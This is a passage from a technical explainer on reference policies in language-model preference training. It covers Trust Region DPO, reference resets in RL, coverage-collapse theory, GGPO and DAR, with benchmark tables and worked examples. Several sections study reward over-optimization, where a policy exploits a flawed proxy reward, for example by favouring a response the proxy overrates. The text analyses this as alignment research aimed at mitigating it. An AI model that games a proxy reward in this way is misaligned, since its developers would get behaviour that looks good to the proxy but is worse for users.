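| 6.9 billion | hard | 39.6 to 37.4 | 49.4 to 41.0 |
| 12 billion | soft | 40.0 to 36.0 | 43.8 to 45.0 |
| 12 billion | hard | 39.4 to 34.2 | 42.0 to 45.6 |

The soft update lost to plain DPO on both tasks at 6.9 billion parameters, and both updates lost to it on summarization at 12 billion. Updating led by an average of only 2 points across the twelve comparisons. Each difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so only updating's 10-point lead on the smallest model is clearly larger than noise. Including the IPO and KTO versions, the methods without updating won 11 of 36 comparisons, eight of them against the soft update.

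In summarization at 6.9 billion parameters, the hard update led by 8 points with DPO, 14 with IPO and 15 with KTO. These leads are difficult to explain because the update came so late that it should hardly have mattered. One pass over 73,396 pairs in batches of 128 takes 573 steps, so an update every 512 steps happens only once, with 61 steps left and the learning rate falling to zero. Chance differences between training runs may be large enough to produce such leads, and a standard error based on test prompts does not include that variation.

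Updating the reference more often gave worse results on dialogue. With τ = 64, which gives 19 updates, Trust Region DPO lost by 51.0 to 29.6 percent at 2.8 billion parameters. KTO's results were erratic. It won by 40.4 to 33.6 percent when the reference was updated at steps 512 and 1,024, but lost by 79.0 to 11.8 percent when it was updated only at step 1,024.

### Llama 3

The gains were larger on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained both a base model that they had first fine-tuned on conversations and the released instruct model. The preference pairs for the base model came from UltraFeedback. For the instruct model, each pair was the best and worst of eight of its own responses, as ranked by a separate model. The length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2, with α = 0.8 or τ = 32, were as follows.

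| Starting model | Loss | Fixed reference | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Base | IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| Base | KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
| Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruct | IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Instruct | KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The standard errors are below 1 point, so the 9-point gain for DPO on the base model is not sampling noise. But Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from an earlier paper whose setup they copied, so differences in training code could account for part of the gain. They also tried eight values of α and five of τ on the base model and scored them on the same benchmark. With α = 0.1 or 0.2, Trust Region DPO scored about 17, slightly below plain DPO.

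Starting from the base model, DPO's score on Arena-Hard rose from 15.9 to 21.3 with soft updates and to 20.2 with hard ones. Starting from the instruct model, it rose from 32.6 to 34.7 with soft updates but fell to 32.4 with hard ones. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks. On MixEval, a collection of tasks with known answers, the base model averaged 71.2 with plain DPO, 71.1 with soft updates and 71.3 with hard ones, so the updates did not improve general knowledge or reasoning.

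The strong dependence on α is puzzling if the merge happens at every step. The reference would then lag behind the policy by (1 − α)/α steps on average, which is nine steps at α = 0.1 and a quarter of a step at α = 0.8. If a pair's margin rises by 0.1 nats per step and β = 0.05, the training weight would be 0.489 at α = 0.1 and 0.4997 at α = 0.8. In both cases, the reference would barely restrain training, which would push up every margin at a nearly constant rate.

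Less frequent merging would make α matter more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of Trust Region DPO, in the widely used training library TRL, that merges only once every set number of steps.

### Quality at a given distance from the SFT model

To study over-optimization, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter dialogue model with several penalty strengths. They measured each policy's KL divergence from the original SFT model, even when the reference had been updated. GPT-4 then rated each policy's answers to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as coherence, correctness and harmlessness. At small divergences, fixed and updated references gave similar average ratings. As divergence increased, ratings began to fall at a smaller divergence with a fixed reference than with an updated one, which also reached a higher peak.

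If every round of training reached its optimum, updating the reference would only weaken the penalty, so the two curves would coincide. The gap must therefore come from rounds that miss their optimum, or from noise in the ratings.

One comparison supports the idea that less probability leaked to responses outside the stored data. Plain DPO at β = 0.01 and Trust Region DPO at β = 0.03 ended up about equally far from the SFT model. In theory, the hard update should produce this match, because two updates divide the run into three rounds, and three rounds at 0.03 correspond to one at 0.01. The match may be partly luck, though, because the rounds were probably too short to reach their optima. At that distance, the policies trained with updates gave higher probability to both the preferred and the rejected texts. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that preventing leakage matters more than making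 rejected texts unlikely. However, the stored texts are a tiny share of what a model can write, so their probabilities are only indirect evidence of where the remaining probability went.

GPT-4 is a more independent judge here than in the tests by Liu and colleagues, where it had also labeled the training pairs. People labeled the dialogue pairs, so GPT-4's ratings can reveal a decline that does not appear in the training loss. But if GPT-4 and the annotators share a bias, such as overrating confident answers, its ratings will keep rising as the policy exploits that bias.

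A shared bias toward long answers is a less likely explanation, because Trust Region DPO generally produced shorter answers than plain DPO at the same divergence. The exception was the soft update at α = 0.6 and β = 0.01, which produced repeated words, a symptom of over-optimization that Lambert lists. Training and generation both became unstable when α was 0.9 or when the reference was updated more often than every 16 steps. A gold reward would be a stricter test than GPT-4's ratings, and a 2026 comparison that uses one includes Trust Region DPO.

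### Does updating count the evidence twice?

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer y_w to y_l. At DPO's optimum, β(m − m_ref) equals log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the developer then copies the policy into the reference and trains on the same pairs again, the margin m rises by the same amount. After five rounds, β times the total increase in m is 2.03, which is what a single round would produce if 88 percent of people, rather than 60, preferred y_w.

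In the batting-average example, updating the prior ten times on the same 45 at-bats, as though they were 450, would reduce the pull toward the mean from 79 to about 27 percent. The total squared error would roughly double, from 5.0 to 10.5.

The simulation with one preference pair reuses its evidence in this way. But the language models trained on each pair only once, so every round after an update used new pairs. Updating a prior in stages is correct when each stage brings new data. A statistician who processed the 45 at-bats in three groups of 15 would get the same answer as from processing all 45 together.

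DPO differs because each round adds a complete estimate of the reward. If three rounds produce estimates r̂₁, r̂₂ and r̂₃ from separate thirds of the data, the final policy is proportional to

π_SFT exp((r̂₁ + r̂₂ + r̂₃)/β).

Updating the reference adds three independent estimates of the same reward, which should be averaged instead. Their sum is three times their average, so the result is roughly that of one run on all the pairs at β/3, even though no pair is used twice.

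Updating the reference helps when the original β was too strong, as Liu and colleagues found for common DPO recipes, and hurts when β was already weak enough, which may explain the loss with 19 updates on dialogue. Making several passes over the data adds another problem because the policy trains on the same pairs again, and each update returns the training weight on a pair to 0.5 even if the policy has already learned it.

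### Fixed and moving references in ADPO

*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) compared fixed and moving references directly. Its method, Anchored Direct Preference Optimization, extends DPO from pairs to lists of candidates. It raises each candidate's ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) to a chosen power, rescales the results to sum to one, and trains the policy so that they match a target distribution over the list.

The main comparison used synthetic data with four candidates per list and networks of about 50,000 parameters. The fixed reference was a briefly trained network. The moving reference was a copy of the policy, updated every five passes during 80 passes of training. The score is the probability the policy assigns to the best candidate, so guessing uniformly would score 0.25.

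| Problem in the data | Fixed | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise with outliers | 0.702 | 0.780 |
| Different training and test conditions | 0.706 | 0.698 |
| Deliberately flipped labels | 0.740 | 0.785 |
| Very heavy-tailed noise | 0.709 | 0.759 |

These scores are not fully comparable, because Wang computes them from the ratios π/π_ref instead of the policy's own probabilities, so moving the reference changes the measure as well as the training. Immediately after a reference update, the ratios are all 1 and the score is 0.25, whatever the policy has learned.

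Rewards from simulated robots avoid this problem. In these tests, a small network learned from a teacher's rankings of actions. The fixed reference was the network's random starting point, and the moving reference was an average of its recent parameters. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the network's reward was 279 with the fixed reference and 167 with the moving one, though the second figure had a standard error of 227. The teacher's reward was 8,477. On Hopper, a hopping task, the network's reward was 177 with the fixed reference and 856 with the moving one, and the teacher's was 1,170.

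Wang recommends moving references for learning online and fixed ones for learning from a stored teacher, but the Hopper result contradicts the advice on stored teachers. Unlike an SFT model, a random network has no knowledge worth preserving, so the robot tests also provide little evidence about when to replace a good reference. In the January 2026 revision, Wang dropped the comparison from the abstract, which now reports a 30.9 percent improvement over GRPO on reasoning tasks with Qwen3-1.7B.

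Later papers on language models still disagree about which risk is greater. *AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a static reference becomes less suitable as the policy changes, and replaces it with an adaptive one. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), which merges models between rounds of DPO, is motivated by the opposite concern, that training can continue in a biased direction once the reference becomes unreliable.

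## Resetting the reference during reinforcement learning

Trust Region DPO replaces its reference while it learns from stored preference pairs. Developers can also reset the reference during reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps generating new responses and the reward model scores them. Any benefit of resets here needs a different explanation from one argument made for them in DPO, which is that DPO lets probability shift from the stored responses to others that nobody has compared. That argument is weak in reinforcement learning because training scores whatever the policy currently produces.

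### Many rounds as one round

Suppose that every round of training reaches its exact optimum at penalty strength β, with the same reward r throughout. Starting from the reference π₀, the first round gives π₁ = π₀ exp(r/β)/Z₁. The developer copies π₁ into the reference, and the second round applies the same factor again:

π₂ = π₁ exp(r/β)/Z₂ = π₀ exp(2r/β)/(Z₁Z₂).

After k rounds the exponent is kr/β, so the policy is the same one that a single round at strength β/k would reach from π₀.

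In the three-response example, one round at β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. A second round multiplies these by 1, e and e³ to get 0.41, 1.27 and 2.39. Dividing by their sum, 4.07, gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.31 and 0.59. One round at β = 0.5 from the original reference gives the same policy, which has an expected gold reward of −0.86.

The penalty in each round covers only the movement within that round. In the example, the policy's KL divergence from its current reference is 0.30 nats after the first round and 0.67 after the second, but the final policy is 2.21 nats from the original reference. If the proxy reward is normally distributed under π₀, the total divergence after k rounds is k² times the divergence in each round, so ten rounds of 0.5 nats each leave the policy 50 nats from the original reference.

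In theory, resets only weaken the penalty, and a developer could get the same policy by choosing a smaller β at the start. Resets can have a different effect only if training falls short of the optimum in some rounds.

### Summarization with a gold reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested resetting the reference on summaries of Reddit posts in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward and labeled about 278,000 pairs of summaries written by the SFT model. They trained the proxy reward model on those labels, then trained the policies on the proxy reward. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so β keeps its usual meaning. In the runs with resets, they copied the policy into the reference every 200 steps.

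The table gives the percentage of test posts on which the gold reward model preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

| Model | SFT only | DPO | Trust Region DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

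Resets added 16 points for each of the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but nothing for Qwen 1.5B. The table has no error bars, and the smaller Pythia model did slightly better than the larger one with resets. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but the large gains are harder to dismiss.

This is a stricter test of Trust Region DPO than GPT-4's ratings could provide, and the method changed DPO's win rate by less than 2 points in either direction. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO gains little because it has no reward model with sharp peaks to exploit. But Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed that DPO over-optimizes even without a separate reward model. DPO may also gain little because new references give it no new information about the responses the policy has started to write.

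By the identity, some fixed β should do as well as resets. For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues tried six fixed values from 0.03 to 0.08, and none matched the gold reward of the runs with resets. That range should have been wide enough, because one of their runs with resets used β = 0.3, and seven rounds at 0.3 correspond to a single round at 0.043, which falls within the range they tried.

They also tried keeping the original reference and lowering β to β/i in round i, which has the same exact optimum in every round as resetting. This schedule performed better than a constant β but worse than resetting.

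In another comparison, the proxy reward matched the identity's prediction but the gold reward did not. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets had completed six rounds at β = 0.3, equivalent under the identity to one round at β = 0.05. Its proxy reward was close to that of a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06, but its gold reward was clearly higher. If both runs had reached their optima, they would have ended with almost the same policy. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, changing the penalty strength moved training along a single curve of gold reward against KL divergence, whereas resets here seem to have moved it to a higher curve.

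The advantage did not carry over reliably to AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. In that experiment, GPT-4.1 nano served as the gold reward: it labeled the pairs that trained the proxy and judged the final answers against reference answers. The table gives win rates for Qwen2.5 models. The last row uses gradient regularization without a KL penalty.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
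| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Fixed reference | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Ackermann and colleagues repeated the procedure twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with new SFT and reward models. Resets lost to the fixed reference in one repetition, with 22.3 percent against 25.1 percent, and won in the other, with 42.4 percent against 38.5 percent. Resets won two of the five comparisons overall.

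Resetting helped most clearly with the most accurate reward model, where over-optimization should have been the smallest problem. The runs were also short, with at most 500 steps for the smallest and largest models. That allows only two resets at one every 200 steps, and early stopping may have ended some runs sooner.

### Whether flatter optima explain the gain

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatter optima. An optimum is flat if small changes to the model's parameters hardly lower the average proxy reward. Gradient training tends to drift toward flat regions after the reward has stopped rising, so a long round with a strong penalty should end in one. In a flat region, similar responses should have similar proxy rewards. If the true reward also changes gradually between similar responses, a sudden jump in the proxy must be an error. A policy in a flat region should seldom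 produce such jumps, so it should stay where the proxy is more accurate.

They prove the last step as a bound. Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy are close together but differ in proxy reward by more than K, and suppose that the true rewards of such a pair can differ by at most D, where D is less than K. The reward model's average loss on pairs from this policy then exceeds that of the true reward by at least

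2(σ(K) − σ(D))² P.

With K = 3, D = 1 and P = 0.1, the excess is at least 0.01 nats per pair.

The bound shows that jumps imply errors, but a proxy without jumps can still be wrong. A reward model that overrates long answers may change quite smoothly with length, and a policy could converge to a flat optimum of very long answers. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that the proof assumes continuous actions with normal noise and a meaningful distance between actions, which is hard to define for text.

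Their measurements are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it. In a Pythia 1B run, the gradient grew just after each reset, while the reward rose quickly, and shrank after the reward leveled off. The sharpness, measured as the largest drop in proxy reward among 32 random changes to the parameters, fell along with the gradient. The reward model's loss on new responses that the gold model had labeled fell too, so the next round began with a more accurate proxy.

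But the gradient also shrinks whenever a round approaches its optimum, whether that optimum is flat or sharp. When Ackermann and colleagues compared runs at the same reward-model loss, those with resets still had a higher gold reward, so a more accurate proxy cannot be the whole explanation.

Gradient regularization tests the idea more directly, because it favors flat regions without any reference policy. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the training objective. The method had the highest win rate at all three sizes on AlpacaFarm. On the summarization task, a strong setting also reduced the reward model's loss below its initial level, which neither resets nor a fixed reference did. Flatness therefore seems to help, but these results don't show that resets work mainly by producing it.

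The earlier rationale for resets was simpler. ProRL, a training recipe for reasoning, introduced them because the KL term had come to outweigh the reward. If that were the only problem, a lower or decreasing β should have solved it, but in the Pythia runs it did not.

When training was limited to 1,500 steps in total, longer rounds gave a better gold reward at a given divergence from the SFT model, although rounds of 400 steps took too much compute for regular use. Longer rounds have more time to find flat regions, but they also come closer to the exact optimum.

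### How a fixed reference can lose the best response

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a reason why training with a fixed reference might fail to reach its optimum. They study REINFORCE, the basic gradient method behind PPO and GRPO. In the simplest case there is one prompt, and each response y has its own score θ_y, with π(y) proportional to exp(θ_y). The gradient of the average reward with respect to θ_y is then

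π(y)(r(y) − r̄),

where r̄ is the policy's average reward. Because the update is multiplied by π(y), a common response that is slightly better than average can gain faster than a rare one that is much better.

For example, suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 and no penalty changes their probabilities as follows.

| Response | Reward | Before | After one step |
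|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.2000 | 0.1995 |
| Second best | 0.95 | 0.7000 | 0.7029 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.1000 | 0.0975 |

The average reward rises from 0.865 to 0.867, yet the best response becomes less likely. Exact reweighting by exp(r/β) never lowers the best response's probability. At β = 1, it would raise that probability from 0.20 to 0.22.

The loss of coverage here is tiny, but Huang and colleagues construct problems in which it becomes enormous. They measure coverage by the average number of responses a policy must produce before one of the best appears. In their problems, the starting model needs at most six. They prove that before REINFORCE brings the average reward to within ε of the maximum and keeps it there, the number of responses needed grows to exp(c/√ε) for some constant c, even though the reward rises throughout that phase. They call this coverage collapse.

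The best response recovers very slowly because its tiny probability multiplies its gradient, so the number of training steps is also at least exponential in 1/√ε. Cutting ε to a quarter roughly squares that number. With only 17 draws from the starting model, best-of-n sampling would have included a best response more than 95 percent of the time.

The result holds for every penalty strength, including no penalty. To get within ε of the maximum, a policy with a fixed reference needs a β of about the size of ε or smaller, because a stronger penalty would keep it further away. A penalty this weak has little effect until a response is already very rare. With β = 0.01, a response that has become 22,000 times rarer than under the reference gains the equivalent of only 0.1 in reward, and its low probability still shrinks the gradient. The theorem assumes exact gradients and a separate parameter for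 each response, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses can explain the result.

### Many easy rounds

A strong penalty prevents coverage collapse but keeps the policy close to where it started. Resetting the reference allows continued progress under a strong penalty. Huang and colleagues call their general method Approximate Policy Mirror Descent. In each round, it makes the latest policy the new reference π_t, then trains the next policy to approximate π_t exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one.

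For exact rounds, a short argument shows how fast the policy improves. After t rounds, the policy is the optimum for strength β/t from the original reference, so no other policy has a higher penalized reward at that strength. Compare it with a policy that draws from the original reference but keeps only the best responses. If the original reference produces a best response with probability p, that policy earns the maximum reward, and its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/p). The average reward after t rounds therefore falls short of the maximum by at most

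(β/t) log(1/p).

With p = 1/6 and β = 1, the shortfall is below 0.05 after 36 rounds. The best responses also become more likely in every round.

In practice, each round has some error, and these errors can accumulate. The main theorem of Huang and colleagues gives a tolerance for them. Let C be the average of 1/p over prompts, and let T be the number of rounds. If each new policy is within 1/(64 C T² log(eT)) nats of its target, the final shortfall is at most (β/T) log(2C). For most prompts, every policy along the way also produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model does.

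This condition is demanding. With C = 6, β = 1 and a permitted shortfall of 0.05, the theorem requires 50 rounds, each within about 0.0000002 nats of its target. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though common practice is very far from meeting it. Huang and colleagues observe that developers often take only one to four gradient steps per batch, and their theory suggests solving each round more thoroughly. Ackermann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that longer rounds gave better results.

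To show that ordinary training can meet the condition, Huang and colleagues analyze a simplified PPO without clipping. Training adjusts only a single layer of weights on top of fixed features, and the reward is linear in the same features. They set β = B, where B is a bound on the size of the rewards that this model allows. The number of gradient steps then grows no faster than C B³/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving ε multiplies that bound by eight. The bounds leave out constants, so they do not predict the length of a particular run. In a simulation based on the problematic case, training converged much faster when the reference was reset every 100 steps than when it stayed fixed.

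The strong penalty keeps every policy in a round close to both its reference and its target, so the gradient for good responses never vanishes. In this theory, clipping limits how much a few extreme probability ratios can affect a batch. Huang and colleagues find that it complements the penalty but does not replace it.

The penalty can also be implicit. One method in the paper draws two responses from the current reference and fits the difference in β log(π/π_t) between them to the difference in their rewards. This resembles DPO with observed rewards, fresh responses and a reset in every round, and it has a bound of the same form. A version that keeps the original model in the ratio has the same optimum as training with a fixed reference, so Huang and colleagues expect it to be prone to the same collapse.

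### Better optimization of a flawed reward

The reward in this theory is the true one. The theorems show that resets can make optimization efficient, but they do not address errors in a proxy reward. If the reward is a proxy, the best responses in the theorems are those with the highest proxy reward.

C exploits the flaw and has the highest proxy reward in the example with A, B and C, so the guarantee means that training will find C. After four exact rounds at β = 1, C has a probability of 99 percent and the expected gold reward is −1.97.

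Slow optimization can even protect against such a flaw. Suppose each of the three responses has its own score. At the original reference, a plain gradient step raises the log-probability of B more than twice as fast as that of C, because C is so rare. Exact reweighting raises C's log-probability about four times as fast as B's. The gradient method therefore reaches B, the good response, first, even though it is the poorer optimizer. This example shows that efficient optimization and a high gold reward are different goals, though the comparison may not carry over to a language model, which shares its parameters across responses.

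The theory therefore doesn't directly explain why Ackermann and colleagues saw a higher gold reward. Their runs with a fixed reference may have lost responses that score highly on both rewards, and resets may have preserved them. Their measurements of gradients, sharpness and reward-model loss don't test this, but a developer could test it by tracking how often the policy still produces the responses with the highest gold reward.

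### Resets in GGPO

Mathematics problems with checkable answers come closer to the setting of the theory, because the reward is right or nearly right. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, use such problems to test a method called GGPO, in which resets are part of the algorithm. It relies on a property of the optimum. Rearranging the formula for π* shows that the adjusted reward

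R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

is the same for every response to a prompt exactly when π = π*. GGPO samples a group of responses and minimizes

β log(average of exp(R/β)) − average of R,

which is zero when all the adjusted rewards in the group are equal and positive otherwise.

For exact rounds, Zhang and Zhang derive a guarantee like that of Huang and colleagues, but they compare the policy with best-of-K sampling from the starting model. Best-of-K makes a response at most K times as likely as it is under the starting model, so its KL divergence from that model is at most log K. After T rounds, the expected reward of a single response from the trained policy is therefore at least that of best-of-K minus (β/T) log K.

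Zhang and Zhang also prove a guarantee for inexact rounds with right-or-wrong rewards. The final policy's reward comes close to the best-of-K reward if there are enough rounds and new prompts and the fitting errors are small. The bound multiplies those errors by a factor that grows with T². It also requires a β on the order of the number of tokens in a response, so that no token's probability changes much in one round. For responses of 1,000 tokens, β would be around 1,000, and raising the odds of a correct answer from 1:5 to 19:1 would take about 4,550 exact rounds. The experiments used β = 0.01 and 50 rounds. Zhang and Zhang note that the theorem's settings may not be the ones that work best in practice.

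They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates with GGPO, GRPO and AGRO, an earlier method that minimizes the variance of the same adjusted reward. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over five mathematics benchmarks, at β = 0.01.

| Method | Fixed reference | Reset every 160 updates | Reset every 320 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.6 | 42.4 | 42.5 |
| AGRO | 41.5 | 45.1 | 43.9 |
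| GGPO | 33.0 | 46.6 | 45.0 |

Most of these figures come from a single training run. The figures for GRPO with a fixed reference, and for the other two methods with a reset every 160 updates, are averages of three runs that differed by only a few tenths of a point. The 14-point gain for GGPO is far too large to be noise of that size.

A weaker effective penalty is unlikely to explain the gain from resets. At β = 0.01, a single round of exact optimization would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰⁰, so even with a fixed reference, the model could almost always solve any problem that the starting model sometimes solves. With a fixed reference, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised GGPO's score only from 31.0 to 33.0, while adding resets at β = 0.1 raised it to 45.5. However, the comparison lacks a fixed-reference run at β = 0.0002, the exact equivalent of 50 rounds at 0.01.

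The rounds were also far from exact. The trained model was correct 46.6 percent of the time with a single response, while the starting model's success rate was 38.6 percent with four attempts, 47.4 percent with eight and 62.7 percent with 32. After 50 exact rounds, a single response should have nearly matched the 32-attempt rate. Part of the shortfall may be a failure to generalize, because the benchmarks contain new problems.

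The way GGPO uses its reference suggests why a fixed one did so badly. Each response in a group gets a weight proportional to

exp(r/β) × π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x).

Correct answers all have the same r, so the ratio alone determines how the weight is divided among them. If the policy has moved 6 nats further from the reference on one correct answer than on another, their weights differ by a factor of about 400. As training goes on, an old reference therefore concentrates the updates on a few correct answers. Resetting the reference returns the ratios to 1. Near the end of training, the log-ratio over whole responses averaged 6.0 nats with a fixed reference and 0.6 nats with resets.

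When Zhang and Zhang removed the ratio from the weights, GGPO scored 45.1. A recent reference was only 1.5 points better than none, so most of the gain from resets seems to come from undoing the harm of an outdated reference. Resets made no difference to GRPO, perhaps because it uses the reference only in a weak KL penalty and not to weight responses.

These results do not measure over-optimization of a learned reward, because the benchmarks use the same kind of answer check as training. The gains show that resets can help a policy learn from a reliable reward.

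### What still limits over-optimization

After enough resets with the same reward model, the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the SFT model and only limits the speed of training. This is the collapse that occurs when a reference estimated from a single task keeps adapting to that task's policy. The developer needs another way to limit the total effect of a flawed reward.

Early stopping is the simplest option, and when each round is solved exactly, it amounts to choosing the penalty strength. A larger β makes each step smaller, which allows a finer choice. In the three-response example with β = 1, the gold reward is 0.27 before the first round, 0.23 after one round and −0.86 after two. With β = 10, stopping after five rounds gives 0.32, almost the highest value on the path, while continuing to round 20 gives −0.86.

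The proxy reward rises in every round, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Ackermann and colleagues decided when to stop their AlpacaFarm runs using the win rate during training, which requires judgements from outside the proxy. If developers use the same judgements to choose the stopping point and to measure the final result, the reported win rate will be too high, for the same reason that the leading batter's early average was too high.

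New labels can correct the reward model. After one round at β = 1 in the example, C has a probability of 0.12, so about 22 of every 100 new pairs would include it, compared with two of every 100 pairs from the original reference. If people label the new pairs and the reward model learns the true values of 0, 1 and −2, a second round from the current policy raises the gold reward to 0.73, whereas a second round with the old reward would lower it to −0.86.

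The reset preserves some of the old mistake, because the new reference still contains the boost that C received in the first round. Returning to the original reference and training with the corrected reward at β = 0.5 gives 0.75. The difference is small here but would grow with each round trained on the faulty reward.

Collecting new labels each round can also shrink the error relative to the true reward. The reward estimates from k rounds add up, as in Trust Region DPO. If their errors are independent, the true reward's contribution to the sum grows by a factor of k but the typical error grows only by √k, so after 25 rounds the relative error is one fifth of what it was after one. If every round uses the same reward model, the relative error stays the same. Errors that all the annotators share do not average out even with new labels. Ackermann and colleagues mention updating the proxy with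 data from the current policy but note that this can be costly.

A third option is to limit the total KL divergence from the SFT model, whatever the current reference is. Each round could still use a strong penalty toward the latest policy, which makes optimization easier, and training would end when the total reached its limit. The divergence within each round is a poor guide to the total, as the example of ten rounds of half a nat showed. Aouad and colleagues' budget of about log(pM) is one way to set the limit. If some gold judgements are available, a better way is to plot gold reward against total divergence in a trial run, as Ackermann and colleagues did, and set the limit where the reward peaks.

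A developer can also turn the limit into a second penalty, with strength γ, that pulls the policy toward the SFT model. If each round is solved exactly, the policy then approaches the ordinary optimum at strength γ, and its remaining distance from that optimum on the log scale is multiplied by β/(β + γ) in each round. In the three-response example, with β = 10 and γ = 2, the expected gold reward after 20 rounds is still 0.32. Each round is as easy to optimize as before, but the policy can no longer drift all the way to C.

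## References between the starting model and the current one

Resetting the reference makes training easier but removes the lasting pull toward the starting model, π₀, unless the developer adds a second penalty to keep it. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, built a training method around both penalties. Other researchers use a moving average of the policy's parameters as the reference, or train the policy to beat a mixture of itself and π₀. All of these designs use a model between π₀ and the current policy, π_t, but only some keep pulling the policy toward π₀ throughout training.

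### Penalties toward both models

In each round, He and colleagues penalize departure from π₀ with strength αβ and departure from π_t with strength (1 − α)β. Together these act as one penalty of strength β toward the geometric mixture of the two models, so the best next policy is

π_next ∝ π₀^α π_t^(1−α) exp(r/β).

If each round is solved exactly and the reward model stays the same, the policy approaches the ordinary optimum for the fixed reference π₀, as it does when resets are combined with a second penalty. Here the penalty strength at that optimum is αβ. The reference is fixed when α is 1 and reset every round when α is 0.

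He and colleagues argue that ordinary training confines the policy to the overlap between a region near π₀, set by the penalty, and a region near π_t, set by PPO's clipping. As π_t moves away from π₀, the overlap shrinks and excludes good responses, whereas the mixture moves with the policy. A simpler explanation for the extra movement is that the mixture's lasting pull toward π₀ has strength αβ instead of β.

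The update discounts old rewards much as a power prior discounts data from earlier patients. Apart from constant factors, the current policy is π₀ exp(u), where u contains every reward applied so far, and the mixture is π₀ exp((1 − α)u). The mixture keeps π₀ in full and raises the factor from earlier rewards to the power 1 − α, which corresponds to δ in the power prior. The discount repeats every round, so a reward from k rounds ago has weight (1 − α)^k, and the weights sum to at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, a reward model used in every round has at most ten times the weight of a single use, however long training lasts. As in the power prior, the discount doesn't adapt to new data, so α stays the same even if new labels show that an earlier reward was wrong.

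### DAR and its results

Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR) approximates each round by weighted supervised training. It samples four responses per prompt from the current policy, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and rescales the results to a standard deviation of 1 across the batch. It then trains the policy on each response with weight (π₀/π_t)^α exp(A/β), capped at 20, where A is the rescaled reward.

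The cap weakens the pull toward π₀. In the main experiments, α was 0.1 and β was 0.05, so a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap. For a response one standard deviation above average, the ratio π₀/π_t has no effect until the response is e¹⁷⁰ times more likely under π_t than under π₀. At these settings, DAR imitates all above-average responses almost equally, and π₀ mainly affects the weights of responses near the average.

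He and colleagues trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and to give helpful or harmless answers in dialogues. A larger Qwen model supplied the rewards, and an OpenAI model judged how often each trained policy beat the starting model. The baselines included RLOO, a method related to GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses in its group.

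| Policy and judge | Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, GPT-4 Turbo | RLOO | 77.6 | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2, GPT-4 Turbo | GRPO | 83.0 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2, GPT-4 Turbo | DAR | 98.3 | 93.2 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5, GPT-5.1 | RLOO | 68.8 | 84.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5, GPT-5.1 | GRPO | 68.3 | 77.7 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5, GPT-5.1 | DAR | 80.1 | 86.5 | 81.3 |

DAR's lead on summaries was much larger than the variation between three random seeds, but it barely led on harmlessness with Qwen2. Using an outside judge reduces the risk that these gains come from errors peculiar to the model that supplied the rewards. Some risk remains because the scores from Qwen2's annotator had a correlation of 0.80 with GPT-4's, and the two may share biases. In another test, the rewards came from a model fitted to human preferences, and α and β were both 0.5. DAR's length-corrected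 win rate over the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.2 percent, compared with 52.3 percent for RLOO and 50.5 percent for GRPO.

These comparisons change the training algorithm as well as the reference. When He and colleagues kept the two penalties but replaced the weighted imitation with an ordinary policy gradient, training became unstable and the reward collapsed.

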